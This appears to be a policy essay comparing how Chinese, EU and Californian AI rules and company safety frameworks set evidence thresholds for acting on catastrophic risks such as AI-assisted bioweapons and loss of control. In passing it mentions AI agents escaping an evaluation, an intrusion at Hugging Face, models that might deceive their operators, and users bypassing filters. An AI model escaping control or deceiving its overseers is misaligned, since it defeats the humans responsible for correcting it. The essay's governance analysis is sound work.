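TC260 chooses remedies but doesn't specify what evidence should trigger them. The contents pages of Framework 3.0 list no chapter or appendix on the quality of evidence.

### Two uses of the same list

If a document sets no threshold for how much evidence justifies action, one official can conclude that none is needed and that every listed risk justifies action, while another can conclude that nobody has to act until a superior decides it is time.

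Suppose a company wants to publish an AI tool that designs proteins. The first official finds the Framework's entry on biological weapons, which says that AI can help non-experts, and refuses permission. The second finds no sign that the tool has helped anyone make a weapon and approves it. Both officials have followed the text. This choice is realistic because many such tools are already public. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools, of which 61.5% were fully open source. Another study, of 375 tools, found that only 3% had any safeguards.

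The clear advantage of the first interpretation is speed. TC260 put loss of control on its list in 2024, when there was little evidence from outside laboratories. The Chinese policy on agents that names "operational loss of control" dates from May 2026, two months before the intrusion at Hugging Face. The list may not have caused the policy, but officials who wanted to act early did not first have to win an argument about whether the risk was real.

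An official who would rather do nothing could just as easily adopt the second interpretation. The measures in Framework 1.0 describe good practice at all times, so new evidence doesn't change what anyone has to do. If a test showed that a Chinese model could deceive its operators, the developer would still have the same list of measures. Critics would also find it hard to argue that a ministry had acted too late, because the list doesn't specify when the ministry should act.

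Permanent measures can protect people even without a trigger. If every developer removed weapons data before training, as TC260 recommends, it would matter less whether anyone noticed when models became dangerous. But the Frameworks are voluntary, and developers have little reason to keep up an expensive precaution against a danger nobody has measured.

### Two uses of the same uncertainty

The Report can also serve opposite purposes. A minister who wants to delay rules on biological risks can quote its "substantial uncertainty" about how much AI increases them, and cite some experts' view that novices still have to find equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. The minister can then argue that it is reasonable to wait for better studies.

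A politician who wants a law this year can cite the same document. Bengio and colleagues warn that risks are not necessarily low just because a team of testers finds none. They also write that managing a loss of control "could require substantial advance preparation despite existing uncertainties". Both politicians quote the document accurately, but reading all of it would not show which of them is right, because that depends on thresholds the writers were not asked to set.

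The Report probably makes delay easier to defend than action. It comes out about once a year, and each edition has evidence gaps, so a government can always wait for the next one and say it is respecting the science. A list makes this harder to justify because it doesn't imply that better knowledge is coming.

A government can repair the Report's omission more easily than the Framework's. It could, for example, require developers to add safeguards once two independent trials show that AI makes novices significantly more successful at laboratory work. The Report already reviews such trials, and its next edition would show whether the condition had been met. A government that started from the Framework could write the same law, but would need someone else to collect and judge the evidence.

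### The safeguards of 2025

In 2025, three AI companies had to set their own thresholds when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues summarise what each company did.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 at its third safety level, its first model released at that level. Testing had not produced definitive evidence of a dangerous capability, but the company could not rule out that further testing would. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking as "high capability" and activated the corresponding safeguards for the first time. It called this a "precautionary approach", given the lack of "definitive evidence". Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk, and the company added further protections.

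All three companies had a high harm threshold and a very low evidence threshold. Their remedy was moderate, as they sold the models with extra measures such as filters that block dangerous questions and answers. They combined an evidence threshold close to Wingspread's with the kind of cost-effective remedy that governments intended at Rio.

The full Wingspread version would have been much harsher. Developers would have had to prove that their models were safe, but Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Filters would not have solved this, since determined users can get past some of them. A regulator applying the worst-case rule would probably also have kept the models off the market, unless someone argued that they might speed up a vaccine in a pandemic. That argument would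 bring back Sunstein's objection.

A low evidence threshold also gives companies a good reason to test. A developer that has to add safeguards whenever it can't rule out a danger may avoid that expense by testing carefully, while one that has to add them only after finding evidence of danger may prefer not to look for it. The weakness of the 2025 arrangement is that each company judged its own results and could have changed its own policy.

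Neither the Report nor the Framework would have required the same response. The 2025 edition of the Report was already out, but no edition requires anything of developers. Framework 1.0 was out too, and a company following it would have removed sensitive weapons data before training, whatever the tests later found, and traced who was using the model and for what. TC260's general advice to remove features that people might abuse could cover filters, but an inconclusive test would not have created any new duty.

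TC260's remedy of removing harmful training data may suit Chinese developers better than filters would, because many of them publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads a model can remove or bypass many of its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that a model trained without harmful data can lack the dangerous knowledge and resist attempts to add it later. But filtering training data is expensive and error-prone, and the virology papers that could help an attacker also help people who develop treatments.

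The laboratory trial of models from mid-2025 later found no significant advantage for novices on its core tasks. This doesn't show that the safeguards were a mistake, because no one had those results when the companies released their models. The filters also had fairly minor drawbacks, using some extra computing power and probably blocking some honest questions from biologists. Withdrawing the models altogether would look much worse in hindsight.

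### Bottom-line thinking

Chinese officials call preparing for the worst "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维). The bottom line is the limit below which a situation must not fall. In January 2019, Xi Jinping told senior officials at the Central Party School to apply this thinking to major risks, both "black swans", which nobody expects, and "grey rhinos", which people can see coming but ignore. The foreign ministry uses the same image when it promises to hold on to the "bottom line of security" in AI.

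In *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (2025), Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, turns the idea into a proposal for preventing an AI disaster on the scale of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. His preventive measures cover safety thresholds, worst cases and redundancy.

For Weng, a safety threshold is the point up to which people can still control the risks of a particular system. He argues that a fixed threshold will either be so strict that it holds back the technology or go out of date as soon as conditions change. He therefore wants the threshold to be adjusted continually, using data from inside the system, from its surroundings and from past incidents. Developers would have to explain each change to outside reviewers and show users the current level of safety. If a change made the service worse, they would also have to compensate users for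 their losses.

Unlike Framework 1.0's permanent measures, this part of the proposal responds to evidence. But Weng doesn't explain how much evidence should be needed to move a threshold, or how far the threshold should move.

Evidence has no role in Weng's treatment of the worst case, in which AI escapes human control, and values, technology and social order all collapse. He writes that designers should treat such scenarios as certain threats rather than low-probability events. He proposes physical cut-off devices that work independently of the software, like the relays that trip an electrical circuit. Robots would need a deposit proportional to the greatest damage they could do, and development teams would bear lifelong responsibility for extreme failures. If any region detected an extreme risk, authorities could freeze the relevant functions of similar systems worldwide until they had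 been assessed.

Treating a possibility as a certainty is a good way to make engineers design a cut-off switch, but a poor way to set a budget. In the earlier ministry example, an attack would cost 1,000 and had a 5% chance of being real, so complete protection was worth at most 50. If the ministry treated the attack as certain, it would pay up to 1,000. Unlike Gardiner, Weng does not require the outcome to be realistic, so the ministry would also have to treat every other disaster someone could imagine the same way.

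At worst, the worldwide freeze could itself kill people, if hospitals and water companies had come to depend on the frozen functions. The third part of Weng's proposal, redundancy, reduces this danger. He wants a city that runs its services with the latest AI to keep a basic offline version that can maintain water and power. Developers would have to offer at least three backups for each point of risk, using very different technical methods, and third parties would test them.

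The requirement that the backups differ is important because it makes them less likely to fail together. If three backups each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together only one time in a thousand. If all three depend on the same base model, a single flaw could disable them all, and they could fail together close to one time in ten.

Redundancy is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because it can be justified with little evidence about any particular threat. An offline system keeps the water running whether the main one failed because of an attack, a programming error or an official freeze. Redundancy helps much less against a biological attack, because a backup system can't replace the people who are harmed.

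Bottom-line thinking is therefore close to precaution, especially the worst-case rule. Unlike the Wingspread version, it lets companies develop AI without first proving it safe. Weng insists that his worst-case measures are not meant to restrict technological progress. For ordinary risks, he cites the legal scholar Su Yu's work on the precautionary principle and concludes that authorities may act once a developing risk gives them reason to expect harm, which permits action but does not require it.

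Weng's article is one student's proposal, and official policy matches it only in part. Framework 2.0's "circuit breakers" resemble the cut-off devices Weng proposes. But Weng would hold developers responsible for life, while Framework 3.0, according to OhmyNews, includes sandboxes in which companies are exempt from liability under certain conditions.

### Chinese rules before release

China's binding rules are more precautionary than its risk lists, at least for some risks. Rules issued by the CAC and six other agencies have applied to public generative AI services in China since August 2023. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm with the regulator.

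TC260's February 2024 document for these assessments does set an evidence threshold. The provider must put at least 1,000 sampled test questions to its model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The provider must also supply the results, so the burden of proof is on the company, much as the Wingspread group wanted. Like most of China's binding AI rules, the document focuses mainly on the content of the model's output, including political content.

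TC260 can therefore write an evidence threshold when it wants one, and the document is some evidence that the committee does not avoid numbers on principle. But a threshold is much easier to write for content than for loss of control, because a tester can quickly count bad answers.

Regulators and companies have also accepted commercial costs for these rules. The Standard reports that Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished writing the rules, and released several major products once the rules took effect. This is good evidence that Beijing will sometimes put security first, because the products were valuable and most of the feared harm had not happened. It is weak evidence about how Beijing would treat catastrophic risks, which were not the reason for the delay.

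The 2023 rules also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory in China could run agents like the ones that escaped from OpenAI's evaluation, and the rules would not apply until it released a product to the public.

The policy of May 2026 deals with agents more directly. Besides the duty to detect and block improper behaviour, it tells developers to guard against poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and flaws in their systems. It also says that users should know what an agent decides on its own and keep the power to make the final decision. The Standard calls the document both a policy and a set of rules and mentions no penalties, so the policy's legal force is uncertain.

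China has begun drafting a national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI expects to be the first of its kind in the world. The standard would be mandatory, but it is not yet in force. China has already published a standard on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, according to OhmyNews, but the Z in its number means it is guidance.

### Frontier rules abroad

The European Union and California have binding rules aimed more directly at catastrophic risks, but these rules leave more judgement to developers.

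California's law SB 53 has an unusually precise harm threshold. It covers risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing such risks, follow it and report serious safety incidents. The law therefore sets the first part of a precautionary rule, the harm to be prevented, but lets each company decide the other two parts in its plan, which are what test results would count as dangerous and what it would do about them.

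The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply, and more than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues.

| Measure | Legal force | Main risks | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Binding | Political and other harmful content, privacy, discrimination | Offering a service to the public |
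| China's policy on agents, May 2026 | Official policy; penalties unclear | Operational loss of control, poisoned data, system flaws | Developing an agent |
| China's standard on agent safety | Mandatory once issued; now being drafted | Unsafe behaviour by agents | Not yet settled |
| Framework 3.0 | Voluntary | All listed risks | Nothing specific |
| EU AI Act, advanced general-purpose models | Binding, with a voluntary code | Large-scale harm | Mainly the computing power used in training |
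| California's SB 53 | Binding | Catastrophic incidents | Computing power and the developer's revenue |
| Companies' own safety frameworks | Voluntary, though SB 53 makes large developers publish and follow one | Mainly weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research | The company's own test results |

Some of the companies' remedies are more drastic than anything in the Chinese measures described here. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, OpenAI promised to halt development at its highest risk level until its safeguards met the required standard, and Meta promised to stop development. These promises depend on the companies' willingness to keep them. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept some and neglected others.

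Someone also has to check whether a case has reached a trigger. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has special requirements for "high-impact" uses in ten areas, such as health care and hiring. OhmyNews reports that by September the government had received only about a dozen requests to confirm whether a system counted as high-impact. This may be because few uses qualify or because few companies want to ask.

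Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before the developer releases a model. China's regulator checks models before release, but mainly for content. A model with dangerous biology skills could therefore pass a Chinese review because it answers political questions acceptably, or go on sale in California because its developer judged the danger small.
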